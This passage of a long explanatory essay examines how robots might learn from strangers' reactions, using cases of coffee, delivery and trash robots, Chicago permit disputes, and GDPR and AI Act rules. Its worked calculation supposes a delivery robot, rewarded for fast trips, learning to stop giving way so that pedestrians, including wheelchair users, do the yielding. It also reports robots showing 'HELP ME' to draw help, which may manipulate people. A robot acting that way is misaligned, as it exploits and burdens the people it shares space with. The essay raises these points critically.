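To deal with this noise, Stiber, Khan and colleagues suggest that a robot could detect where people are looking, use the rest of the scene to work out what they are reacting to, and give more weight to a reaction that several members of a group share than to one person's. The last idea is appealing because the robot doesn't have to understand the reaction, but whether it works depends on why the group members share it.

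Suppose each customer laughs at an error with probability 0.5, and laughs in the same period without an error with probability 0.2. For one customer the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If three people judge separately and all laugh, the ratios multiply to 2.5³, or about 15.6. If only one of the three laughs, the silence of the other two counts against an error, and the ratio is

2.5 × (0.5/0.8)² ≈ 0.98

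so the robot should ignore the lone laugh. This is just what the researchers propose.

Now suppose that one person's laugh always sets off the rest. Everyone laughs if at least one person would have laughed anyway, and for three people the ratio is

(1 − 0.5³) / (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 1.8

This is lower than the 2.5 for one person alone, because a larger group has more people who might start laughing for no good reason. Starting again from a belief of 20 percent, the robot should conclude the following when it sees everybody laugh:

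| Group size | If people judge separately | If one laugh sets off the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 80% | 31% |
| 7 | 99% | 24% |

If a robot treated the reactions of a group of seven people as seven independent judgements, it would become almost certain that an error had occurred, even though the evidence should barely have changed its estimate.

Real groups fall somewhere between the two columns, and there is good evidence that they are not in the first. Straßheim, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *SPREAD, a framework and open-source R toolbox to quantify behavioural contagion*, analysed 1,032 laughs from 28 groups of three people in conversation. They compared the timing of the laughs with a baseline in which each person's laughs were shuffled at random over the conversation. Somebody else laughed within two seconds of a person's laugh 3.6 times as often as expected by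 chance. After 2.23 percent of laughs, both of the others laughed within one second, compared with 0.035 percent expected by chance.

Shuffling rules out coincidence, but a joke that all three people found funny would also bunch their laughs together. This is the main difficulty for a robot, since its own error could be the joke. Obayashi, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *The other person's smiling amount affects one's smiling response during face-to-face conversations*, avoided the problem by controlling one side of the conversation. Forty people each talked to a listener who had instructions to smile less, moderately or more. The speakers smiled more when the listener did, and this difference came from the instructions rather than a shared joke. However, the effect was clear only when both were of the same gender, and there were only two listeners.

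The size of a group's reaction can also vary for reasons unrelated to its cause. Mann, Faria and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of audience applause*, filmed 107 students in six audiences after short talks and found that people started clapping at a rate proportional to the share of the audience already clapping. When the researchers repeatedly simulated the same audience and talk, most rounds of applause came to between 9 and 15 claps per person, but some went past 30. Applause follows a convention that laughter at a robot does not, so the numbers won't carry over. But a robot that treated the longest laugh as a sign of its worst error could be wrong for the same reason.

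A robot could adjust for whether a customer is alone or in a group. *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children* cites a diary study in which students were over 30 times as likely to laugh with others as alone, so the robot would need a different baseline for each case. According to *Robert Provine*, an article on the psychologist's laughter research, laughter also spreads far more readily between acquaintances than between strangers. Three strangers who grimace at once are therefore better evidence than three friends who do, but groups who go for coffee together are mostly friends.

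Influence between people can improve the evidence too. In the hallway, when one person reacted, others often joined in with explanations of their own. If one customer says there is no capsule, and a second looks and agrees, the second opinion is not independent, but it is better evidence than a laugh caught from someone else, because she checked. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments on group estimates with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helps or harms depends on the conditions, including what people thought at the start. If they all start with the same wrong idea, such as that the arm is crushing the cups, their agreement does not guard against the error. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who learn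 each other's estimates move towards the common ones, and can end up agreeing on a value far from the truth.

Weighting shared reactions also works better for some questions than for others. Several observers can help establish whether the capsule went in, since that question has one right answer. But whether the robot is in somebody's way may concern only one person. On a narrow pavement, the rule would discount the wheelchair user's reaction because nobody else shared it.

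It would have been simpler for the hallway robot to ask, as the laboratory robot of Stiber, Taylor and Huang did. A customer waiting five minutes for coffee has time to answer, and in a group the robot could ask whoever had placed the order. The hallway system included software for spoken conversation, built on a language model, but the researchers left it off because they wanted to study a non-social robot.

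## Delivery robots and the pedestrians who share the pavement

Unlike the customers in the hallway, who had walked up to the coffee robot and ordered from it, most people who meet a delivery robot are on their way somewhere else. Starship's robots have driven around the English city of Milton Keynes since 2018 and around Northampton since 2020, so residents have had years to get used to them. The robots are knee-high boxes on six wheels that weigh about 35 kilograms and carry a flag on a pole.

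Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, studied what people do when one of these robots comes along. Two of the researchers spent three days in the two places between August 2022 and March 2023, following robots and filming with a phone and an action camera. On some trips they followed their own order from the café to the delivery point. The third researcher spent a week in Tallinn, Estonia, checking whether the observations held on the streets there. The researchers report about 12 hours of video. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, give about 6 hours for the same three days, probably because the earlier figure counts both cameras.

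A few people waved at a robot, shouted at it or grabbed its antenna. Far more often, people paid it no obvious attention but still changed their pace or path to let it through. Pelikan and colleagues call this *accommodation work* and argue that the robots could not complete their deliveries without it.

### Three encounters

Two pedestrians were walking side by side on a pavement just wide enough for both when they saw a robot coming towards them. Well before they reached it, they moved into single file. The robot paused beside a metal post and drove on, and the two squeezed past the post along the edge of the kerb. People rarely comment on manoeuvres like this. A camera on the robot would have recorded two people walking one behind the other, which looks like ordinary walking. To recognise it as a reaction, the software would have to detect that they had been side by side and infer that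 they would have stayed that way if the pavement had been clear.

In another clip, a robot steered around a bin and some rubbish bags as someone pushing a buggy came the other way. The person moved the buggy towards the shop fronts to leave room. The robot kept drifting towards the shops, so the person pulled in closer still and had to stop. As the robot straightened up and drove past, the person blew out their cheeks in exasperation. Reeves and colleagues point out that on a British street, people would normally let someone with a buggy go first where space is tight.

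This reaction came late, like some of those in the hallway. By the time the person's cheeks moved, the robot was already correctly driving straight ahead.

A window cleaner noticed an approaching robot, stopped work and made space for it. A person would probably have hurried through, but the robot slowed down. The cleaner said "come on, then", perhaps for the researcher who was filming, and then "hurry up", and gave the robot a little kick. Pelikan and colleagues note that the kick might look like abuse to someone who had not seen what came before it. A robot that treated the kick as a penalty for coming too close would learn to hang back, although the cleaner wanted it to go through the gap.

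Pelikan and colleagues are wary of the word "bystander" because many of the people a robot passes, like the window cleaner, are at work in the street. Someone who has to interrupt a job several times a day for another company's deliveries seems to have a stronger claim to be considered than someone who passes a robot once.

The researchers chose these clips to illustrate kinds of behaviour and did not count how often each occurred. They could not tell whether a person was meeting a robot for the first time or the hundredth, or whether a remote operator was driving it. Their presence with cameras may have made some people more patient.

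Studies elsewhere have found much the same pattern, however. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul, where the robots had been running for over a year. People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely gave way themselves. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial because their paper is mainly about the method.

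Sudden stops cause a different problem. At the entrance to a shopping centre, one of the Starship robots braked for a pedestrian who had crossed in front of it. A second pedestrian, who had been waiting, seems to have taken the stop as an invitation and stepped out, and the robot then started moving towards them. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), who recorded six hours of video of cleaning robots at a European airport, discuss this as the "halting problem" in *Walking with Robots*. People cannot tell whether a robot has stopped for them, so they stop too, and everyone waits to see who will go. A robot that learned from the second pedestrian's hesitation would be learning from a misunderstanding its own braking had caused.

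### What silence can mean

A robot that interpreted silence as approval would count nearly everyone in these videos as approving. Some of that silence could be approval, but it could also be indifference or resignation, and the three would look almost identical to a camera. Cheon and Shin found a good deal of indifference to the robots among people who spent much of their time on the streets in Seoul. The person with the buggy seems more resigned. Pelikan and colleagues warn that making room for a robot does not imply accepting it.

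Asking people is a better way to find out, and Yu and colleagues did so during their 15.5-hour trial of the stuck robot on their Sydney campus. Their estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,200 people walked by, and somebody helped 29 times, or about once per 450 passers-by. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and left. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but walked on, mostly because they thought of it as someone else's property or felt unqualified to intervene.

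So at least nine of the 21 knew something was wrong and gave no sign of it that a robot could use. These were mostly students, and keeping quiet about a stuck robot is different from keeping quiet about one that has pushed you off the pavement. But the reason about property could easily apply to both, because if you think of a robot as a stranger's belongings, you may not feel that its behaviour is yours to correct.

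People may also hold back because they think the robot is recording them. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed a trial of delivery robots in Pittsburgh for *Sharing the Sidewalk* and overheard two house painters discussing a robot. One offered the other $30 to urinate on it. The other laughed and said he thought the robots all had cameras, so their owners would know if anybody touched them. A robot that learned from this encounter would have recorded his laugh but could have missed that the cameras may have deterred him.

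Even when people do react, their reaction may have little to do with what the robot just did. In Seoul, office workers on their way to lunch tended to see the robots as a nuisance, and one complained that a robot was "just in the way". Workers coming back from lunch were more likely to find the robots endearing, and some patted them. If, at half past twelve, a company changed how its robots overtake people and then checked reactions at one, it would see an improvement, but the cause could be that people had eaten. Comparing the same hour on different days would avoid this mistake, as long as similar people were on the street.

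### Why people help a stuck robot

Kiwibot's delivery robots ran in Pittsburgh from June to December 2021 in a pilot organised by the city. Weinberg and colleagues watched them for 25 hours over 16 visits and interviewed eight pedestrians. The robots often got stuck on cracks, grates and other obstacles, and pedestrians sometimes rescued them.

One woman found a robot with a front wheel caught at the edge of the pavement. She put her hands on her hips, pursed her lips, raised an eyebrow and frowned at it. After about a minute she spoke to it softly, lifted it out, patted it and walked off smiling. Software that scored her face would have recorded disapproval followed by approval, although the robot had done nothing in between. The frown was probably concentration, and the smile was about what she had done.

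Others helped for different reasons. A construction worker lifted a vacuum tube that lay across the pavement so that an approaching robot could pass underneath. He smiled and nodded at it, so he may have enjoyed helping, but lifting the tube also kept the robot from getting stuck where people were working. In England, a passer-by interrupted their walk to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot. That might have been kindness, or simply what people do when they see someone waiting to cross. The window cleaner also helped, in a way, by kicking the robot to get it to leave.

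Dobrosovestnova's (2025) doctoral thesis on Starship's robots, *Inconsequential encounters*, combined street observations with interviews, surveys and an analysis of online comments. She found that people can see helping a robot as care, as work, or as a dependency that the robot should not have. Weinberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in Estonia, where pedestrians freed robots from heavy snow and some social media commenters objected that the helpers were giving delivery companies free labour. A robot that treated every rescue as a sign of goodwill would miss this objection, because resentful helpers also get it moving.

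Four of the people who helped the robot in Sydney said they did so partly because they believed their help would train its software. Two others were thinking of someone connected with the robot, such as a customer whose delivery would be late. The first four meant to give explicit feedback, but a researcher was steering the robot with a gamepad.

The safest thing for a robot to learn from being rescued is that the spot has a hazard, such as a grate that traps wheels, and that it should take another route. It can learn this without knowing why the person helped. A robot rewarded for getting free quickly might instead learn that asking for help works. If it isn't penalized for needing rescue, it has no reason to avoid the grate next time. Towards the end of the Pittsburgh pilot, the robots began to sound a siren and display "HELP ME" when they were stuck. A woman talking on her phone went straight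 to one of them, eased it out of a grate with her foot, and then photographed the "THANK YOU" on its screen. Weinberg and colleagues ask whether a robot that acts as if it is in distress manipulates the people around it.

This evidence comes from fairly easy conditions. Many of the routes had wide or quiet pavements, and the robots did not operate in heavy rain or snow. Residents placed only nine real orders, and Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters with pedestrians. Passers-by had no way of knowing that nearly all the trips for which they stepped aside or stopped to help were simulated deliveries, which inconvenienced them without benefiting any customer.

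### How a robot could learn that people move

Outside a grocery shop in one of the English towns, a robot drove straight at three people walking together, although the pavement had plenty of room for it to go around them. They spread out into an arc around it, and it braked and then carried on. Reeves and colleagues note that people usually expect a lone walker to go around a group, so the encounter reversed the convention.

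There is no evidence that Starship's robots learned to do this from pedestrians' reactions. But a robot that learned from the results of its trips could easily arrive at the same behaviour, because in its data people would nearly always get out of the way. Suppose that giving way costs a robot 3 seconds. If it keeps going, it loses nothing when the other person steps aside and 5 seconds when it has to brake. If people step aside with probability p, the average cost of keeping going is

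5 × (1 − p) seconds

This is less than 3 seconds whenever p, the share of people who step aside, is above 0.4. If p is 95 percent, it is a quarter of a second, and a robot rewarded for fast, smooth trips would hardly ever give way.

Pedestrians would learn too. The pair who went into single file did so early, apparently because they expected to have to move aside. As more people come to expect this, p rises, and the robot rates continuing even more highly. The company's data would also keep looking better, with fewer sudden stops and shorter delivery times, while pedestrians did more of the work of making way.

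Delivery robots in Seoul already ask people to move, by sounding a car horn or playing a polite recorded request when somebody blocks the way. Cheon and Shin noticed that the robots did this only for people, and stayed silent when the obstacle was a dog, a banner, a box or another delivery robot. This is sensible because a banner can't move aside, but it also means that the robots asked for room only from those who could be inconvenienced by making it.

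A delivery robot can disrupt people who never come near it. In Pittsburgh, a woman with two small dogs stopped to photograph a robot, and the dogs began to bark. She pulled them back and stepped into the street to keep them away from it. A cyclist swerved around her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. She then told the observer how curious she was about what the robot was delivering. A robot that listened for comments would have picked up only her friendly reaction and missed the cyclist, who had been in the most danger but had already left.

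A designer could subtract pedestrians' delays from the robot's reward, but the robot would have to estimate how each person would have walked if it hadn't been there. Weinberg and colleagues describe a study at Northern Arizona University that avoided this problem by recording things an observer can see. The researchers noted when people swerved or stopped to avoid a robot, and measured the time between the person and the robot reaching the point where their paths crossed. They found that many encounters could have led to a collision and that cyclists had slightly more trouble than pedestrians. Measures like these count people who don't speak or show a reaction on their faces, but miss early adjustments, like the change to single file.

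### Pedestrians who cannot step aside

Suppose that one person in a hundred cannot get out of the robot's way. In the calculation above, those encounters add 0.05 seconds to the average time lost by keeping going, which is far too little to change what the robot learns. The people who most need the robot to give way therefore have almost no influence on its policy, even though it brakes for every one of them.

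Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw disabled people near the robots in Pittsburgh, but interviewed one wheelchair user. She and her caretaker had met a robot at a crosswalk and stopped halfway to watch it. She liked its "little face" and gave it 5 out of 5 for safety, explaining that the robots stop if something is in their way and "won't move again until the other thing has moved".

Her opinion deserves weight because it is the only one in the study from somebody in her position. The rule she describes works on a wide crossing but could fail badly on a narrow pavement. If the robot stops and waits for her to move where a wheelchair has no room to turn, it avoids a collision but blocks the way, and neither of them can go anywhere.

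Delivery robots have blocked kerb ramps, which people in wheelchairs need to get on and off the road. During a pilot in Pittsburgh, a robot blocked access to a ramp. A person on foot could have stepped over the kerb beside it, but someone in a wheelchair who had just crossed the road might have had to stay there among the cars. Restaurant Business reported that a city council member in Glendale, California, told colleagues he had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. Reading people's faces would not have helped there, because a robot that cannot drive cannot move out of the way, and someone has to collect it.

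Response time matters a great deal. Pittsburgh's task force on disabilities told city officials that an hour was too long to leave a rental scooter blocking a pavement, and Weinberg and colleagues apply the same argument to robots. Averages hide the problem because an hour's delay for one wheelchair user adds up to the same total as a 4-second delay for each of 900 people, and nobody would think the two equally bad.

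Robots could also misread deaf and blind pedestrians. A deaf pedestrian would not hear the horn or the recorded request that the robots use in Seoul, and a robot learning from their response could mistake the failure to hear for a refusal to move. A blind pedestrian may not know that a quiet, knee-high machine is there, so their lack of reaction would not mean they were indifferent to it.

There is little research on this. The two people who followed the robots in England are not disabled, and they acknowledge that this shaped what they noticed. Weinberg and colleagues did no research specifically with disabled people and recommend that future pilots do so. The robots would also collect little useful data in some of the places that are hardest to get around. When Kiwibot mapped Pittsburgh's Garfield neighbourhood, much of it was too difficult for the robots because pavements were cracked,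 obstructed or missing, conditions that are often difficult for wheelchairs too.

### Complaints, petitions and permits in Chicago

A pedestrian who gets no response from a robot can complain to the city that allowed it onto the pavement. A complaint is explicit feedback, and it can raise issues that a frown can't convey, such as privacy, the number of robots, or whether they should be there at all. People in Chicago have had a long argument about issues like these.

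In July 2022, Chicago announced a pilot programme for delivery robots (City of Chicago, 2022). One city department licenses the companies and manages the terms jointly with the transportation department. Mayor Lori Lightfoot presented the programme partly as a way to learn how the robots would fit into sidewalk traffic. According to CBS News, Coco received its licence in November 2024 and Serve launched in September 2025. The transportation department said it was assessing whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". To judge that, the city needed some way to find out whether pedestrians were inconvenienced.

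Supply Chain Dive reported that the city planned to check complaints and feedback sent to 311, its non-emergency service, and to consult the robot companies and food vendors. Officials also hoped for as much community engagement as possible. Pedestrians, unlike the companies and vendors, would usually have to contact the city themselves. Someone who loses four seconds stepping around a robot is unlikely to do that, even if it happens every day, so a complaints line is much better at picking up one serious incident than a small nuisance shared by thousands.

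Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, instead started a petition asking the city to pause the programme until it had released its findings on safety and accessibility, held a public hearing and set clear rules. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that more than 2,350 people had signed by 8 December 2025 and that over 350 had submitted incident reports. The signatures are weak evidence of the balance of opinion, because people who like the robots or don't care could not register that on the petition. The incident reports can't give an accident rate without the total number of encounters. But each report can describe what happened and where, which makes it far more useful for fixing a problem than a frown recorded by a camera.

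In early 2026, Coco and Serve wanted to expand across Chicago's 1st Ward, which includes Wicker Park and Logan Square. The ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, held a public meeting and ran a survey. Of the respondents, 83.7 percent strongly disagreed with the expansion, according to WBEZ (2026), and La Spata refused it. *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that the survey drew about 500 responses. Its headline overstates the decision, because Coco kept its existing service in the east of the ward.

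An average Chicago ward has around 55,000 residents, so only about 1 percent of them answered the survey, and people who were annoyed had more reason to answer than people who weren't. The true level of opposition could be much lower. Still, roughly 400 strong objections make it hard to assume that people who walk quietly past a robot are content with it. Some respondents may never have encountered a robot, since the question was about streets where the robots did not yet operate. A survey can record their objections before the robots arrive, which a robot learning from reactions could not do. The survey may also leave out people who work in the ward or walk through it every day but live elsewhere.

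Customers can opt out of robot delivery in the app they use to order, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Pedestrians who wanted to avoid the roughly 100 robots in the city at the time had no such setting.

Publicity can get a faster response than a petition or a survey. When the runner's video of clustered Coco robots spread in September 2026, the company said that it had cleared them within minutes, corrected the routing behaviour and added safeguards, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). Lincoln Park residents then complained about blocked sidewalks more generally, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Publicity works for problems that look striking on video, such as a row of robots filling the pavement or a robot crashing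 into the glass of a bus shelter. A single robot drifting towards a buggy is less likely to draw attention. After a Coco robot and a Serve robot each crashed into a bus shelter earlier in the year, city departments contacted both companies to find out what had happened, Government Technology reported.

Permit conditions can protect people who never complain, film anything or answer a survey. San Francisco requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet of a delivery robot throughout testing, according to San Francisco Public Works. If a robot blocks a ramp, someone is close enough to move it, whatever the person waiting can say or do. But officials have to foresee the problem, and companies applying for permits have more time and reason than most pedestrians to argue about the wording. McDevitt reported on a proposed Chicago ordinance that would renew Coco's permit and also let its robots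 carry advertising for other businesses. Advertisers would then have an interest in where the robots go, and would probably prefer the busiest pavements.

In October 2026, two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, as CBS News reported in *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy violations* (2026). These are only allegations, but they matter for learning from reactions because a robot must record and analyse a stranger's face to interpret it, which could give pedestrians a new reason to object.

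Even so, Serve expanded in December 2026 to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot cannot continue past May 2027 without the City Council's approval. Before then, the city could send observers to count how many people stop, turn back or step into the road when a robot passes, as the researchers in Arizona did. The counts would include people who never call 311, but would miss anyone who has begun to avoid the street.

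## Trash-collecting robots in a New York square and the question of consent

In the autumn of 2022, two bins on wheels drove around Astor Place, a busy plaza in Manhattan, and collected rubbish from people at the café tables. Two Cornell Tech researchers sat nearby and steered them with joysticks, though the bins appeared to drive themselves. The researchers were there to record how people reacted. The robots did not learn from anyone, but the researchers later turned the recordings into a dataset for others who want robots to understand such reactions. People in the plaza had no chance to decide beforehand whether to contribute.

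*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes each robot as a 32-gallon barrel on the motors of a recycled hoverboard, grey for landfill or blue for recycling, that could communicate only by moving. The researchers had first proposed robotic chairs, but moving chairs could have hurt someone, and the plaza's managers liked the idea of a bin because people often left rubbish on the tables. According to IRL-CT's project page, *Social Signaling in Urban Public Human-Robot Interaction dataset*, the researchers deployed the robots on five early afternoons between 21 September and 12 October.

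### What people did with a moving bin

The researchers found 274 interactions in footage from the robots' cameras. In 118 of them, a person and a robot negotiated over a piece of rubbish. In *SSUP-HRI*, Bu and Ju (2024) counted how these negotiations began and ended. People held up or waved an object in 47 cases and walked towards the robot in 37, while the robot approached first in 23. People most often ended the interaction by walking away, also in 47 cases, probably because they had no reason to stay after getting rid of their rubbish. A robot that treated every departure as a rejection would have counted many of its successes as failures.

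People also read meaning into movements that had none. Some asked a robot whether it wanted their rubbish and took its wobble on the uneven ground as a yes. One girl dropped her rubbish in and, when a technical fault delayed the robot's response, asked it "No?" When the grey robot got stuck, the blue one bumped it free, and another girl wondered if they were fighting.

A woman who had used the robots before then asked the barrel aloud if she could put her rubbish in, waited for it to come closer, said this meant yes, and thanked it. Bu and colleagues think she was showing this second girl what to do, because she hadn't waited for an answer in her earlier encounter. A robot trained on her behaviour would probably learn that people like it to hesitate before taking their rubbish.

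Other people reacted to what they thought the robots were for. A French couple assumed they were part of a prank and played along. A man followed the grey robot, asked passers-by who was responsible for it, and pulled it over after one of them said "I love them." Bu and colleagues assume he associated the robots with surveillance. If they are right, the robot could not have satisfied him by learning to drive differently. Waldron (2023) reports in *(Almost) everyone likes a helpful trash robot* that most people welcomed the robots but a few raised their middle fingers at them.

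The team also interviewed 65 individuals or groups. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras, and one called that aspect "kind of intrusive and perhaps non-consensual". The true share of worried people could be higher, since those who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse an interview. Many interviewees wanted to know who had put the robots there and why, which the researchers had deliberately not disclosed. Bu and colleagues conclude that this information would have changed how people behaved.

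### Recording people first and asking afterwards

Each robot carried a clearly visible 360-degree camera that recorded sound and video. Two more cameras, high on the wall of a coffee shop, filmed the whole plaza, and few people noticed them. The researchers put up no signs because, as Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) explain in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, notices might have kept people away or attracted some who came only for the robots. They add that where the law allows filming in public, researchers often prefer to hide their sensors, partly to avoid alerting people who would rather stay off camera. Hiding sensors may produce more natural footage, but it takes away the only choice those people still have, which is to walk another way.

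Cornell's ethics board approved the study and waived parts of the usual informed consent. US federal rules allow a waiver when the research carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done otherwise, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. After people interacted with a robot, a researcher asked them for permission to use the footage and recorded their spoken answer. The team preferred this to a signature because a signed form would have been the only record linking a person to the study. They did not seek permission from passers-by who were only incidentally involved. The business association that manages the plaza gave written permission for the robots to be there. If bystanders started talking with one of the hidden operators, the operator was to tell them that the robots belonged to a university study and offer to answer questions later.

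Filming passers-by without seeking their consent is not unusual, and Yu and colleagues also did so when they recorded their stuck robot in Sydney. But the Cornell team recorded 274 interactions and could interview only some of the people involved. The published papers do not explain what happened to footage of people who left before anyone reached them, or who said no. The man who pulled over the robot appears in a written description, a picture and a supplementary video, but Bu and colleagues do not mention whether he agreed.

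### New uses for old footage

In the summer of 2023 the team took the robots to Albee Square in Brooklyn. Gothamist's *These 'trash bots' have been helping keep Brooklyn's Albee Square clean* (2023) reports that a passer-by asked, "Why does that trash can have a camera on it?" The dataset now holds about 25 hours of video and more than 800 interactions. Bu and Ju hope it will help researchers model how people signal that they want a robot to approach or stay away, and eventually contribute to a general model for robots in cities. Researchers who want access need approval from their own institution's ethics board and must sign a data agreement. This is much safer than an open download, but it leaves each new use to researchers and ethics boards, and the people in the footage have no say.

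One later use shows how far footage can travel from the original event. Bu and Ju (2024), in *ReStory*, set out to make new scenes from old ones, because recordings of people with robots are scarce. A vision-language model writes captions for the frames of two videos, describing each person's posture and what they are doing with the robot. For every frame of the first video, the software then picks the frame of the second with the highest score on

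0.2 × (similarity of posture) + 0.8 × (similarity of interaction)

The demonstration used footage of a woman holding out rubbish to lure a robot over. The software rearranged her frames to match those of a man who had ignored the robot until it drove past him. Seven colleagues then described original and rearranged scenes. Seven of their 14 descriptions of rearranged scenes based on the man's behaviour mentioned that the person was avoiding the robot, compared with four of seven descriptions of the original.

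The test was small, and the software produced only sequences of still pictures that people had to check. But if engineers trained a robot on such scenes, it could learn what avoidance looks like from pictures of a woman who had actually called a robot over. Permission to use a video of what she did does not obviously cover pictures that show her doing something else.

### Being near, being filmed and teaching

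A passer-by could consent to being near a robot, to being recorded by it, or to having her reactions shape its behaviour. She can reasonably accept any of these and refuse the others.

A robot can cause problems by being too close to people, even if it records nothing. When the Cornell team briefly moved the robots to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people complained that the robots were dangerous. Removing the cameras would not have made the island less crowded. Recording raises separate concerns. Someone may be glad that a camera stops the robot from hitting her but not want a company to keep the video.

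Teaching a robot can be objectionable even if the company keeps no video. If pedestrians usually step aside, a delivery robot can learn to keep going, as in the earlier calculation about giving way. The people who stepped aside would then have helped to train a robot that treats them worse. On the other hand, some people want to influence robots without being near them. The residents who answered the Chicago alderman's survey did so without appearing on a robot's camera.

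### Whether a robot may learn from strangers

The simplest argument for learning without permission is that people in public act where anyone can see them. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), about a robot in a church, argues that individuals cannot generally expect privacy in public spaces. It notes that commercial machines such as the robot Moxi and Tesla's cars already record by default, which lets their makers improve them. People also learn from strangers' reactions, and few people would expect a waiter to ask permission before remembering that a customer winced at a dish.

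A waiter also reads people's reactions in public, but customers can see the waiter looking, and the waiter cannot send a recording of their faces to another university. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes privacy violations by robots as a loss of *contextual integrity*, meaning that information moves in ways that break the expectations of the setting. Someone who grimaces in a plaza expects the people nearby to notice and soon forget. The fact that a reaction was visible in public is therefore a better justification for a robot to brake when somebody flinches than for it to store a recording of the flinch for years.

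Another objection is that teaching a robot is unpaid work, like the snow rescues that drew complaints in Estonia. People in Astor Place also cleared chairs out of the robots' way. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to thank or compensate people who have helped. A company could answer that a frown takes no extra effort and that pedestrians benefit from better robots. That is persuasive if the robot learns to leave more room. If it learns who will give way, the benefit goes to the company and its customers, and paying each pedestrian a few cents would not give back the space they lose.

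Learning only from people who have agreed, as these objections might seem to require, would exclude most pedestrians, who never get the chance to agree as customers can when they place an order. In the invented scene on the narrow pavement, this would amount to the customer-only rule, and the robot would push past the wheelchair user.

Asking pedestrians for consent would help only partly, because people who like robots may be more willing to teach them. Suppose 100 people pass a robot and 30 of them find it a nuisance. If 60 percent of the others agree to teach it but only 10 percent of the annoyed do, it will learn from 42 contented people and 3 annoyed ones. Annoyed people will then make up about 7 percent of those it learns from, instead of 30 percent.

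This is a strong reason not to ignore people who haven't consented, but a weaker reason to record their faces. A robot can follow a fixed rule about leaving room for wheelchairs without recording the people who use them. The company still needs to find out where the rule fails, but it can learn that from observers, complaints or paid testers.

### Two robots under European law

Suppose a company builds two delivery robots. One films pedestrians' faces and learns from their expressions, while the other learns only from their movements, such as stopping, swerving or stepping into the road.

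Both have to take into account the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers information about any identifiable person, in public as well as at home. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied the previous law to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed a public footpath.

Article 6 lets a company process personal data only on one of six grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. A contract might cover the data the robot needs about its customer, but the pedestrians have no contract with the company. Their consent would have to be specific, informed and given through a clear action, and walking past a robot hardly qualifies. The company would therefore probably rely on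 legitimate interests, which requires the processing to be necessary for its purpose and fails if the person's interests or rights outweigh the company's. The face-reading robot is harder to defend on this ground, because the company does not need people's expressions if their movement shows well enough that they are being squeezed.

Article 21 lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons related to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. It must also tell people about this right clearly, and separately from other information, by the time it first communicates with them. People can object to research uses too, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest (European Union, 2016).

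The company would find it hard to honour a passer-by's objection. If a woman in a green coat objected, it could search its footage from ten past eight and delete the parts that show her. But to leave her out the next day as well, the robot would have to recognise her, probably by her face. Article 9 restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, and legitimate interests are not among its exceptions, so the company would normally need her explicit consent to face recognition in order to stop the robot from learning from her face.

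The movement-reading robot avoids much of this if it discards its video and keeps only tracks of where people moved. But a track can still identify someone. If only one wheelchair user leaves a certain building at ten past eight every morning, a track of a wheelchair leaving it at that time identifies her.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) adds rules for *emotion recognition systems*, which it defines as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The preamble excludes the detection of an obvious expression or gesture, such as a frown or a moving hand, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A robot can therefore detect that someone is smiling without falling under the definition, as long as it does not infer that the person is pleased.

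This matters for systems like EMPATHIC, which turned facial movements into rewards without labeling any emotion. A company would probably fail if it argued that such a system never infers emotions. The preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, and a score for how much someone liked the robot's last action looks very much like an estimate of satisfaction.

The movement-reading robot has a better case for falling outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. If it only counts how many people step into the road, it infers no emotion. But the definition also covers "intentions", which could cause difficulty, because a robot that predicts whether a pedestrian is about to turn left is inferring an intention from her behaviour. Still, the preamble's examples are all emotions, such as shame and amusement, and it would be strange if the Act treated ordinary collision avoidance as emotion recognition.

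Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU justified the ban by pointing to the imbalance of power in those settings and the intrusiveness of the technology, and the Act's preamble also cites doubts about the science. The ban would probably rule out a coffee robot that learned from students' expressions in a European university hallway. It does not generally cover pavements, but some of the people there are at work, like the window cleaner who kicked a delivery robot. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* emphasises that deployers need safeguards to stop their systems detecting workers' emotional states. A robot that read faces outside a café would therefore need to distinguish waiters from customers before reading anyone's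 expression.

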